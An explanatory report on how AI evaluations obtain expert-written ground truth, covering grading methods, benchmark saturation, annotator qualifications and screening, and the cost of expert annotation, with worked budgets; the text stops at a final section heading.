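# Expert-Written Ground Truth for AI Evaluations: Cost, Annotator Qualifications and Difficulty Ratings

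## What is expert-written ground truth, and why do AI evaluations depend on it?

An AI evaluation, also called a benchmark, is a set of questions or tasks, known as *items*, that researchers give to an AI model to measure what it can do. To score the model's responses, the evaluation's builders compare them with the *ground truth*, which is the answer or set of criteria treated as correct. Almost anyone can supply the ground truth for arithmetic or simple reading questions, but for organic chemistry, oncology or contract law, builders recruit specialists to write the questions, the answers and often the marking rules. People who write, check or grade items are called *annotators*, and expert-written ground truth is the material produced by the specialists among them.

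### Two chemistry questions

Ground truth comes in two main forms, and OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes both within the same field. Its "Olympiad" set came from former medalists and coaches of international science olympiads, and its "Research" set came from doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors.

One Olympiad question asks for five compounds in a chain of reactions. The first is furan-2-carbaldehyde, which contains a five-membered ring, has a molar mass of 96.08 grams per mole and can be made by dehydrating sugars such as xylose. This is a *closed-ended item*, one with a single short answer that a grader can check by matching it to the stored correct answer, called the *reference answer* or answer key. The match need not be exact, since a model that writes "furfural", the common name of the same compound, is also right. Wang and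 colleagues therefore use an *AI grader*, a language model that decides whether a response agrees with the ground truth. They instruct it to allow for equivalent names, equivalent algebra and small rounding differences.

A chemistry question in the Research set describes a two-stage route to an electrically conducting plastic and asks for an analysis: why a chemist would choose that route, how the second stage works, what makes the material conduct. Many different essays could answer it well, which makes it an *open-ended item*. There is no string to match, so the expert wrote a *rubric*, a list of criteria worth ten points in all. A response earns one point, for instance, if it explains that a flat molecular backbone helps charge to move both along a chain and between neighboring chains. The AI grader adds up the points, and seven or more count as a success. (The medical evaluation HealthBench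 also grades by rubric.)

Items of either kind can have a *difficulty rating*, a label or number for how hard they are. The FrontierScience contributors submitted difficulty levels with their questions. Builders can also calculate ratings afterwards from results. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, rates each question by the fraction of models that answered it correctly.

Closed-ended items are much easier to grade, and they have dominated the field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 17.1% used AI graders and 13.0% used human ratings. But relying on easily graded items narrows the choice of questions. Wang and colleagues' Olympiad set leans toward physics and chemistry because biology lends itself less to questions answered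 with a number or an expression. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance, makes the broader criticism that even hard exam-style questions leave out the ambiguity and conflicting constraints of real expert work.

### A score is a rate of agreement

Wang and colleagues tell their AI grader to follow the rubric even when the rubric seems wrong. This is sensible, because otherwise the grader's judgments would replace the expert's. It also means that the evaluation measures agreement with the ground truth, which is the same as correctness only where the ground truth is right.

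A little algebra gives the size of the problem for closed-ended items. Suppose a fraction *e* of the answer keys are wrong. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the items with sound keys, and *m* the rate at which its answers happen to match the wrong keys on the rest. Its score is then

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

A model that is always right has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0, so it scores 95% if 5% of the keys are wrong. A weaker model that makes the same mistakes as the question writers can match some of those wrong keys and may even score higher. For a model that gets 30% of the sound items right, the same errors lower the score by at most 1.5 points. Faulty keys therefore matter little while a test is new and every model does badly, but they become a serious problem as the best models approach a perfect score. The share of expert-written answers that are wrong varies a lot between evaluations.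 With a rubric, one bad criterion can be enough to lower a good response from seven points to six, and so from success to failure.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of software-repair tasks whose ground truth consists of automated tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) recounts OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models failed most often had tests that rejected working solutions, so faulty tests accounted for part of the models' apparent limits.

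### Why builders turned to specialists

For a long time, benchmark builders could get ground truth cheaply from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for low pay, or from existing material. In Bean and colleagues' review, 38.2% of benchmarks drew on human exams and other existing sources, and 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. An old exam comes with its answers, but it may also be in the model's training data, in which case a high score reflects memory. Exams are also written for people. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is a poor guide to how a model handles larger numbers.

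Models then passed 90% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which is why Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, asked specialists for harder questions. Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common this problem is. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest level anyone has observed. Their index divides the gap between the first and fifth models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, so a smaller result means more saturation. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation. The exact count is uncertain because the index deliberately treats large tests as much smaller than they are, and under the textbook assumption only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changes, though, so it is probably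 more reliable than the count.

Expert authorship helps somewhat to keep benchmarks from saturating. Akhtar and colleagues found expert-curated benchmarks less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, but the crowdsourced ones are older on the whole and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated, so the effects of authorship and age are hard to separate. Switching from closed-ended to open-ended items made no clear difference. Expert-written benchmarks can still saturate over time. PhD-level specialists wrote GPQA, a multiple-choice science test released in November 2023. GPT-4 scored 39% on it at the time, against 70% for human experts. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

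The other reason for the move is that ordinary annotators often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had four physicians assess 150 AI answers to patients' questions; by their combined ratings, 44% had low accuracy. The researchers then showed a selection to 300 members of the public, mixed with answers from doctors. Participants did about as well as chance at guessing whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, and were just as confident when wrong as when right. They also rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid as the doctors' own, so using such ratings as ground truth would reward plausible mistakes.

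Experts and lay judges also differ on questions of taste, where there is no correct answer. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) asked 28 trained writers and 131 lay judges to compare human and AI imitations of well-known authors, without telling them which was which. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the trained writers preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases, while the lay judges preferred the AI's. The lay judges mostly cited flow and clarity, whereas the writers looked at narrative voice, imagery and syntax. After the AI was trained on an author's complete works, the writers preferred its version 62% of the time. These results don't prove the writers right, but they do show that the choice of annotators can decide whether the human or the AI version wins.

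Some crowd workers' errors may come more from lack of care than from lack of knowledge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares subject experts, attentive non-experts and crowd workers who labeled the same 20 texts from the same written instructions. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that AI models also agreed about, but only 60% of the time on texts that divided the models. Attentive non-experts showed a similar pattern, while crowd workers agreed less on both kinds of text. So with good instructions, attentive non-experts may label nearly as well as experts, and on contested texts an expert's label is one opinion among several.

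Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that crowds can label simple images or sort text by sentiment, but fail when the judgment needs domain knowledge. They work at or with Forum AI, a company that builds expert-based evaluations, so they have a stake in this conclusion. They also cite a finding from the psychology of expertise that expert intuition is trustworthy only where the field has stable regularities and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Medical diagnosis arguably meets that condition, but long-range political forecasting does not, so a credential adds little to the ground truth there.

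Data companies such as Scale AI, Toloka and Turing are replacing low-cost click workers with physicists, biologists and engineers, according to The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering*. Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol have studied this change from the specialists' perspective. According to Rutgers University's account of their work, a few large annotation firms hire experts by the hour and sell the resulting data to AI labs.

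### Accuracy, number, difficulty, cost

The builder of an AI evaluation has four competing goals: correct ground truth, enough items to tell models apart, items hard enough that the best models still fail some, and a cost someone will pay.

A score on a finite test is an estimate, and it becomes more precise as the number of items grows. If a model scores *s* on *n* items, the standard error is roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and the 95% margin is about twice that. On 100 items, the size of the public FrontierScience Olympiad set, a score of 77% has a margin of about eight points either way. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. The comparison is a little more precise because both models answered the same questions, but a one-point gap is still almost no evidence of which is better.

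Suppose a team has 600 hours of expert time (the figures here are invented). Each item takes two hours to write and one to check, so the team can produce 200 items, and a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. If 10% of the answers are still wrong after the check, a second checker who spends another hour per item and catches half of the remaining errors would reduce that to 5%. The team could then produce only 150 items, and the margin would grow to 6.4 points. Later, the best models start to score too high, and the team wants harder questions. If these take four hours to write and two hours for each of the two checks, the team can produce only 75, and the margin at the same score is about nine points. Producing 200 items with this difficulty and accuracy would take 1,600 hours.

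In practice the last step is worse than this arithmetic suggests, because harder items also tend to have worse ground truth. After testing 21 models, the *BioEVAL* team had 17 groups with domain experts review 40 questions in one shuffled list: the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly. The reviewers recommended keeping 15 of the easy questions unchanged and revising five. They recommended keeping only four of the hard questions unchanged, revising 14 and removing two. The sample is small, and a recommendation to revise a question does not necessarily mean that its answer was wrong.

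There are two plausible reasons why faulty questions cluster among the hardest ones. A question that is hard to answer is also hard to write and to check. A question with a wrong answer key also looks hard, because every competent model is marked wrong on it, so anyone who selects the questions that models get wrong will collect faulty ones along with difficult ones. This second mechanism does not depend on human authors. *RankJudge* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI graders that software generates without human annotation, and a human audit found that its problem items also clustered at the top of the difficulty range, where the items that best separate strong graders are found. The obvious remedy is more review by better-qualified people. However, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that experts at the frontier of a field may disagree about an answer, so settling it takes deliberation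 among several of them, which adds to the cost.

### Work done once and work done for every model

The cost also depends on whether experts write the test items, grade the responses, or both. Experts write each item and its reference answer or rubric once, and these can be reused for every model tested afterwards, but they have to grade every new response.

For open-ended items, marking the responses can take experts far longer than writing the items. Wang and colleagues tested nine models on the Research set and averaged 30 trials for each, which comes to 16,200 responses on the 60 public items. If a specialist needed 15 minutes to mark each response, the marking would take about 4,000 hours, while writing 60 items at five hours apiece takes 300. Each additional model would add 450 hours of marking. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for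 an expert oncologist. Builders have experts write the rubrics once and AI graders apply them thousands of times, mainly to avoid this time and expense.

Experts still have to grade some of the same responses as the AI grader, because, as Unell and colleagues point out, that is the only way to check that it marks as an expert would. Their method for choosing which responses to send to experts cut the number needed by about a third compared with choosing at random. Writing the ground truth is also one-time work only while the test remains useful. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep about 65% of a test set fixed, so that they can compare results over time, and to replace the rest as the subject changes.

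## Who counts as an expert, and how are experts chosen and checked?

In recent evaluations, benchmark builders use "expert" both for people with specialized knowledge and for people with less expertise. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how natural language processing papers reported their annotators between 2018 and 2025, sorts annotators by level of expertise. It counts medical professionals, lawyers and trained linguists as having specialized knowledge when they work on a relevant task. It rates students in a related field, and people who only report some relevant experience, as having medium expertise.

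### What recent evaluations required

Some benchmark builders recruit experts by profession. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected work tasks from 44 occupations and asked for experts with at least four years in the occupation and a résumé showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 practicing lawyers grade AI-written legal documents. HealthBench relied on 262 physicians, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) covers 26 medical specialties.

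Other evaluation builders recruit by degree. For *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used ten "PhD-level" annotators to check research reports by AI agents. For *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired 36 "experts in writing" to score AI-written texts. The table compares these evaluations with Humanity's Last Exam and *Xpertbench*.

| Evaluation | What the annotators did | Who they were |
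|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Wrote exam questions and answers | Mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees |
| HealthBench | Wrote medical rubrics and judged responses | 262 physicians |
| GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues | Wrote work tasks and graded the results | Professionals with at least 4 years in the occupation (average 14) |
| JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues | Graded legal documents | 51 practicing lawyers with 3 to 35 years' experience (median 10) |
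| *Xpertbench* | Wrote professional tasks and rubrics | More than 1,000 researchers and practitioners with at least 3 years' practical experience |
| DRBench Pro, Huang and colleagues | Checked reports against rubrics and rated their quality | 10 "PhD-level" annotators |
| RAVEL, Feng and colleagues | Scored AI-written texts | 36 people with at least a bachelor's degree, 23 of them studying for a master's or PhD |

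Some of these entries are requirements for taking part, and others only describe the people who did. GDPval required applicants to have at least four years of experience, whereas the JudgmentBench lawyers reported a median of ten years.

The qualification also has to suit the work. For most of their labels, Huang and colleagues' annotators decided whether a report contained a particular piece of knowledge, and were instructed not to fill gaps from their own knowledge. A careful reader without a doctorate could probably do that. But people from the same pool of ten also rated 72 reports, on topics from twelve domains, for breadth, depth and overall quality. Judging depth requires some idea of what the report left out, and ten people are unlikely to have specialist knowledge of twelve domains. Huang and colleagues don't give the annotators' fields.

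Feng and colleagues are more specific about their 36 annotators, of whom 29 studied subjects such as literature, history, journalism or psychology and seven studied engineering. Many of them would probably count as medium on the survey's scale. That could affect the results, since Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that trained writers and lay judges sometimes prefer opposite texts.

### Screening, from application to removal

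Screening usually starts with documents. Patwardhan and colleagues followed up the résumé with a video interview and a background check. ByteDance reports that contributors to *Xpertbench* hold 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licenses, and a license at least shows that an outside body has tested its holder. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark about the accuracy of AI research reports, called for PhD-level annotators with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the area they would be checking. Publications are useful evidence because anyone can look them up.

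Next, applicants do a sample of the work. Those for Xpertbench took an exam in their field, then completed a trial task under the same instructions as the real ones. A senior annotator reviewed the result and returned or rejected it if it fell short. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, put more weight on the trial than on credentials. They needed people to decide whether long AI reports and coding sessions met particular rubric criteria, so they had several professional annotation teams label a pilot set and kept the most accurate team in each domain. The chosen teams all scored above 90%. Before the real work began, Peng and colleagues trained them further, answered their questions and rewrote the guidelines to prevent errors like those in the pilot. Choosing the best of several teams on one test slightly overstates the winner's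 accuracy, because luck affects who comes first. Still, the hired annotators' labels later matched those of an independent internal group on 90.4% of the criteria, so the pilot scores were probably not just luck.

Calibration compares an annotator's judgments with answers that senior people have already agreed on. In *SIQA* (2026), a benchmark about the quality of scientific images, annotators rated images on a five-point scale, and could continue only if their ratings had a Spearman rank correlation above 0.8 with the senior annotators' consensus. This statistic compares the order in which two people rank the same things. Without ties, it is

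ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of images and *d* is the difference between an image's two ranks. If an annotator ranks five images and swaps two neighboring pairs, Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is exactly 0.8, which isn't quite enough. An annotator who rates every image one point too low, on the other hand, gets a perfect 1, because the order is right. So a test of this kind suits work where only the ranking matters, and a pass mark on a rubric needs a check on the level of the scores as well.

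Short tests also let weak annotators through. Suppose a builder requires 18 correct answers out of 20 (the figures here are invented). An applicant whose long-run accuracy is 95% passes about 92% of the time, and one whose accuracy is 80% passes about 21% of the time. If half the applicants are of each kind, about 18% of those who pass are weak. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 90, fewer than 1% of the weaker applicants pass, but senior experts first have to agree on 100 answers.

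Builders therefore keep checking experts' work after it has started. The SIQA team had experts audit a random sample and re-annotated any batch that showed a systematic deviation. They also limited sessions to about an hour, followed by at least half an hour of rest, presumably to reduce mistakes from fatigue. DeepFact's annotators knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests. For Xpertbench, senior experts spot-checked about 30% of tasks, and at least one other expert reviewed every rubric. The rubric review matters because each contributor could submit at most three tasks. If the spot checks fell at random, someone who submitted all three had a 0.7³, or about one in three, chance of never being spot-checked.

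The last step is to remove experts whose work is weak or inconsistent, as ByteDance did when choosing the final Xpertbench team. This is easy to justify when an expert gets questions with agreed answers wrong, but harder when they only disagree with their colleagues, since the dissenter is sometimes right. Feng and colleagues took a related approach, asking the five annotators who had agreed most with the others to recheck all the data planned for release. That probably removes careless errors, but it also gives the final word to the annotators with the most conventional judgments. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement between annotators, warns that uniform groups of experts can agree closely while sharing the same biases.

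Builders can also check whether a result depends on any one annotator by recalculating it without each annotator in turn. Yang and colleagues generated their legal documents at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two documents, they preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. With any one lawyer left out, the figure stayed between 66.1% and 67.5%.

### Do credentials predict good annotation?

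The DeepFact annotators were highly qualified for their task. Each proposed six research questions in areas where they had published. AI systems wrote a report on each question, and the annotator chose the three reports they felt most confident about. They then labeled claims from those reports, working alone, and were right on only 60.8% of the hidden test claims.

This is probably because checking a claim in a research report can mean finding and reading several papers, and even active researchers don't know the whole literature of their field. DeepFact concludes that expert labels made in a limited time are unreliable for such complex claims. I wouldn't be surprised if people without credentials did even worse, but the study didn't test any, so we can't tell from it how much the credentials helped.

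*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot in which non-specialists graded work that experts had also graded. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded 48 AI answers to specialized biology questions, using the same rubrics as three doctoral-level biologists. Three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays that trained essay graders had already marked. On average, the non-specialists' grades differed from the experts' by 18.7% of the grading scale in biology and 15.9% for the essays, the latter a little under one point on a six-point scale.

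It is hard to tell whether an error of 0.187 is large, because the comparison doesn't include how much one biologist's scores typically differ from the others'. If that difference were 0.15, the research assistants would be nearly as good as a biologist, and if it were 0.05, they would be much worse. The essay graders also had a training module and the biology graders didn't, so the two results are weak evidence about which subject needs more expertise. The non-specialists also had rubrics that broke each biology answer into as many as 22 items, and someone who can apply such a rubric may be unable to write one.

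Where a task needs little specialist knowledge, crowd workers can come close to experts. *Why They Link* (2026) compares the two groups on the reasons people put links in social media posts. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.793, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the annotators in the main study was only 0.216 on a similar measure. The two figures are compatible if the comparison with experts used the workers' combined labels, since a majority vote cancels many individual errors. This fits the earlier result for attentive non-experts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*.

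More experience within a profession has no obvious effect either. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers across levels of experience picked out the better document more reliably when they compared two side by side than when they scored each against a rubric. The advantage was smallest among the most senior lawyers, and individuals varied a lot. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 20.8% of family medicine cases and 24.1% of emergency medicine cases, and no two specialties differed significantly. We can't tell from either result whether senior or specialized people are more often right.

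A better study would give the same items to specialists in the exact topic, people from a neighboring field and laypeople, and would settle the correct answers independently. None of the studies above does this. They also test labeling and grading, whereas builders mostly need specialists to write questions, answers and rubrics. I expect knowledge of the field to matter most for that writing.

### Why a PhD in the broad field may not be enough

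A doctorate certifies deep knowledge of a topic much narrower than the name of the degree suggests. A chemist who makes drug molecules may not have studied quantum chemistry since university. Some dataset builders therefore measure how well each annotator's expertise matches each item. For *ReviewScore* (2025), a dataset about misinformed criticisms in peer reviews, annotators were grouped by common research interest, and each group chose eight papers to work on. The annotators had 3.93 publications on average, and the average relevance of the papers to their expertise was 4.06 out of 5, with no paper rated below 3. Yang and colleagues used a simpler method, letting lawyers skip tasks outside their area.

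Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam with outside specialists, AI models and internal experts, and could not settle 689 of them. They tagged each of these with the kind of expertise that might resolve it. Missing expertise was only one obstacle. Some questions depended on unusual assumptions or outside references, and experts still disagreed on others, so finding the right specialists would not quickly settle all 689. Zhai and colleagues also limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and treated fields with less clear-cut answers cautiously.

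When experts must closely match the topic, the number of suitable people shrinks quickly as the topic narrows. *DeepFact* describes having several experts check each claim as impractical, since so few share the same specialty. Those who do may also have trained in the same places and read the same papers, which makes them more likely to share biases, a risk *Counting on Consensus* warns about.

### False credentials and undisclosed AI use

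Benchmark builders often recruit through intermediaries, so they depend partly on someone else's checks. Forty of the 51 JudgmentBench lawyers came through the data company Snorkel AI, and the other 11 through the pro bono programs of two large law firms. Unlike an employer vouching for its own lawyers, a data company has to verify people it doesn't already know. Xpertbench recruited contributors through direct registration, peer referrals and vendor partnerships.

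GDPval's background check and video interview make it harder to invent a career or borrow someone else's résumé, but they can't show who does the work afterwards. Hidden tests help because they measure the work itself, and an annotator with false credentials who labels everything correctly does not harm the ground truth. These tests are much less useful for people who write new questions, because there is no agreed answer to check their work against. False credentials are therefore most dangerous in question writing, which is also where builders most need specialists.

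An annotator who secretly uses AI is harder to catch, because the credentials may be real and a strong model may pass the exam, the trial task and the hidden tests. Having two people label each item independently, as Huang and colleagues did, normally exposes careless work, but two annotators who consult the same model will tend to agree, which makes the labels look more reliable than they are.

The damage depends on the annotator's task. If the annotator copies reference answers from a model, that model and closely related ones will match even the wrong answers, which raises their scores. If the annotator uses a model to grade responses for checking an AI grader, the builder may end up comparing the AI grader with itself. A *model filter* keeps only items that chosen AI models fail to answer correctly. It gives some accidental protection for closed-ended items, because a model will probably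 match a reference answer copied from it, and the filter will then discard the item. A wrong answer copied from a model outside the filter can still get through.

Openly declared AI use is common. Xpertbench's experts started from rubrics drafted by Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feng and colleagues replaced the human reference text with a model's in the 10.5% of cases where the model's version won a blind comparison. Because the use is disclosed, readers can allow for it when interpreting the scores, for instance by checking whether they favor the models involved.

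Builders can make secret use of AI harder by controlling how annotators work. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study used a custom web interface that timed each judgment, and they took a median of 4.7 minutes to score a document against a rubric. A judgment made in a few seconds is worth checking, although an annotator who knows about the timer can wait before submitting. Patwardhan and colleagues asked graders for detailed written justifications, but a model can write those too. Asking annotators to explain a few of their decisions in a live conversation would probably be a stronger check, because it tests whether they understand the work they submitted.

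## What does expert annotation cost, and how should a budget be spent?

Builders pay experts mainly through prizes for the best questions, a fixed rate per item, or an hourly rate. The choice partly determines who bears the cost of unusable questions. These differences also make published figures hard to compare, because a price per item may or may not include the unusable questions.

### Prizes, piece rates and hourly pay

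Humanity's Last Exam (Phan et al.) offered prizes of $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, or $500,000 in all. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. The public exam has 2,500 questions, so the prizes come to $200 per question. That is very cheap for graduate-level work, mainly because most of the contributors weren't paid. At least 1,950 of the published questions won no money, and about 13,000 questions had reached human reviewers. If each of those 13,000 took two hours to write and an expert's hour is worth $100 (both figures are assumptions), the writing was worth $2.6 million, or $1,040 per published question. A less famous project probably couldn't attract that much free labor.

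The research group Epoch AI paid mathematicians by the problem to write FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Job postings offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, plus $2,000 a month for full-time contributors. An outside estimate based on these postings put the total cost at $400,000 to $2 million. That estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, but the core benchmark has 300. The same arithmetic for 300 problems gives roughly $190,000 to $1.1 million, or $630 to $3,800 per problem. The upper figure is probably too high, since nearly half of it comes from assuming that 60 mathematicians all received the monthly pay for three months.

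Some benchmark builders also pay reviewers by the question. For *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), a benchmark based on recent scientific papers, PhD students at leading Chinese universities earned 2,500 yuan (about $350) for each question they wrote and 350 yuan (about $50) for each one they reviewed, so writing cost about seven times as much as reviewing. The ratio is much lower when annotators work on existing questions. In *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for finding relevant documents and images, annotators spent about ten minutes on each question and validators spent four. At the base rate of $7 an hour, annotation cost about $1.17 per question and validation cost 47 cents.

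Hourly pay varies widely, and the $500 that Unell and colleagues cite for an oncologist is near the top of the range. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes listings that offer attorneys $400. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares the cost of AI and human problem-solving, gives about $100 an hour for the specialists who wrote and validated GPQA. Universities pay less. The PhD students who validated questions and rubrics for *ResearchQA* (2025) received $25 an hour.

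Pay also depends on location. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of how well AI models advise laypeople on Chinese civil law, paid two experts with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. That is less than 4% of the rate in the American listings, although the jobs were different. Much of the Chinese experts' work was deciding whether short draft consultations left out necessary facts, which took a minute or two per draft.

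Advertised pay varies widely between platforms, even within one country and one broad category of work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the public job boards of companies that hire people for AI training work. On December 4, 2026, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest-paying one. The category mixes professions and levels of seniority, and advertised rates may differ from what people receive. Still, a builder who budgets from a single listing could easily misjudge the cost several-fold.

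### What data companies pay and charge

Mercor, one of the companies that supply AI labs with experts, recruits professionals as contractors. Angelo reported in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (2026) that its listings in January 2026 ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. The average was $86, and the company paid out about $2 million a day. Later in the year Mercor reported an average of $91 and daily payouts of more than $4 million. If the figures are comparable, the hours worked roughly doubled while the average rate rose by only 6%.

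So far, Mercor seems to have met rising demand mostly by adding people, without paying each of them much more. Costs can still jump for a buyer who needs better-qualified annotators than before. Goldman (2024), in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*, quotes the head of an elder-care company whose labeling costs had risen 40% in a year because it needed gerontologists, dementia experts and experienced caregivers. He was trying to cut the cost by bringing in healthcare students and professors.

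The buyer also pays the intermediary. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue goes to its contractors. Customers therefore pay about 1.4 to 1.7 times what the experts receive, so an expert paid $91 an hour costs the customer about $130 to $152 an hour.

Most of this money buys training data. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million for the first half of 2026. About 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Information also reported that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions for one project. Each answer took about two hours, so it cost about $200 before any checking.

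Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from its score. Each task has an instruction and a grader, much like an item in an evaluation. Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 and in rare cases $20,000. An employee of a startup that sells these tasks said that requests for them outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Benchmark builders are thus competing for the same experts with buyers who have much more to spend. Those buyers also have reason to pay for quality, since by one estimate a lab spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task during training, and a bad task wastes that money.

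### A worked budget for 500 questions

Suppose a team wants 500 closed-ended science questions and commissions 1,000 drafts because it expects to reject half. Two experts check each draft independently, and a third settles any disagreement (*adjudication*). The rate of $100 an hour and the 35 minutes per check are *Cost-of-Pass*'s figures for an expert answering one GPQA question, and the other figures are assumptions.

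| Step | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 1,000 drafts | 3 hours each at $100 an hour | $300,000 |
| Two independent checks of each draft | 35 minutes each at $100 an hour, or $58 | $116,000 |
| Adjudication | 30% of drafts, 1 hour each at $150 an hour | $45,000 |
| Management | 25% of the costs above | $115,250 |
| Total | | $576,250 |

Each accepted question costs $1,153, nearly four times what its author earned for writing it. The management line is about what a project lead earns in seven months at $200,000 a year, the terms in Epoch AI's posting for FrontierMath. It also has to cover recruiting people who never finish. Of the 46 people who signed up to annotate for *ResearchQA*, 31 completed the task. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and controlling quality are harder than finding them.

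The total depends heavily on pay. The same plan would cost about $2.2 million if everyone earned the $400 an hour in the attorney listings, and about $140,000 at the $25 an hour that PhD students received. If a data company paid the experts the original rates, and that pay made up 60–70% of its price, it would charge $659,000 to $768,000, or $1,320 to $1,540 per accepted question. This is well within the range that Barber and Denain report for training tasks.

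The rejection rate matters just as much. Let *w* be the cost of writing a draft, *c* the cost of one check, *d* the share of drafts that need adjudication, *a* the cost of adjudicating one, *m* the management rate and *r* the share of drafts rejected. Then

cost per accepted item = (*w* + 2*c* + *d* × *a*) × (1 + *m*) / (1 − *r*)

With the values above, everything before the division comes to $576. The table shows how quickly the cost grows as *r* rises.

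| Drafts rejected | Drafts needed for 500 questions | Total cost | Cost per accepted question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | $288,000 | $576 |
| 20% | 625 | $360,000 | $720 |
| 50% | 1,000 | $576,000 | $1,153 |
| 80% | 2,500 | $1,441,000 | $2,881 |

An 80% rejection rate is plausible. The public version of Humanity's Last Exam contains about 19% of the questions that reached human reviewers, who saw only questions that several AI models had already failed to answer correctly. A builder who wants questions that the best models can't answer should expect to discard many sound ones because they are too easy, and the share discarded for this reason will rise as models improve.

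Rejecting drafts early lowers the cost per accepted question. The budget assumes that the team pays for two checks and any adjudication before it discards a draft. If a model filter removed all the unsuitable drafts before these checks, the cost would fall from $1,153 to $951 at a 50% rejection rate, and from $2,881 to $2,076 at 80%. In practice the saving would be smaller, because a model filter removes easy questions but leaves many faulty ones for the human checkers.

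The team could also pay only for accepted questions. At $300 per question, this would cut the cost of writing from $300,000 to $150,000, but writers would do the same amount of work. A writer who spends three hours on each draft and has half of them rejected would earn $50 an hour instead of $100. Prizes are riskier still for writers, since even the author of an accepted question may get nothing. Experienced specialists with other offers may decline such terms or spend less time on each draft.

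### What more items buy

For a given number of items, the margin of error is widest when a model gets half of them right. At that accuracy, the 95% margin is about 7 percentage points with 200 items, 4.4 with 500 and 2 with 2,000. At $1,153 per question, these tests would cost about $231,000, $576,000 and $2.3 million. Halving the margin requires four times as many items, so going from 500 to 2,000 would add about $1.7 million to the cost and narrow the margin by just over two points.

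This arithmetic assumes that the items are independent. Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark from Mercor and the legal AI company Harvey, has 1,749 tasks, and its top score is 27.4% with a stated margin of 5.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, about 260 independent pass-or-fail tasks would produce it, while 1,749 would produce a margin of about two points. The leaderboard may use only part of the set, or its margin may account for similar tasks tending to be solved or failed together. Either way, a builder who pays for a thousand variations on a few themes gets less precision than the item count suggests.

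Adding questions also doesn't fix wrong answer keys. In the worked budget, a third check of the 500 accepted questions would cost about $36,000, including management. The same money would buy 31 more questions, which would narrow the margin of error by about 0.13 points. If the check found and corrected two wrong keys, it would remove an error of up to 0.2 points for a model that gets half the questions right, and up to 0.4 points for a nearly perfect one. When more than a handful of keys are likely to be wrong, the extra check is the better use of the money.

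### More items or more raters per item?

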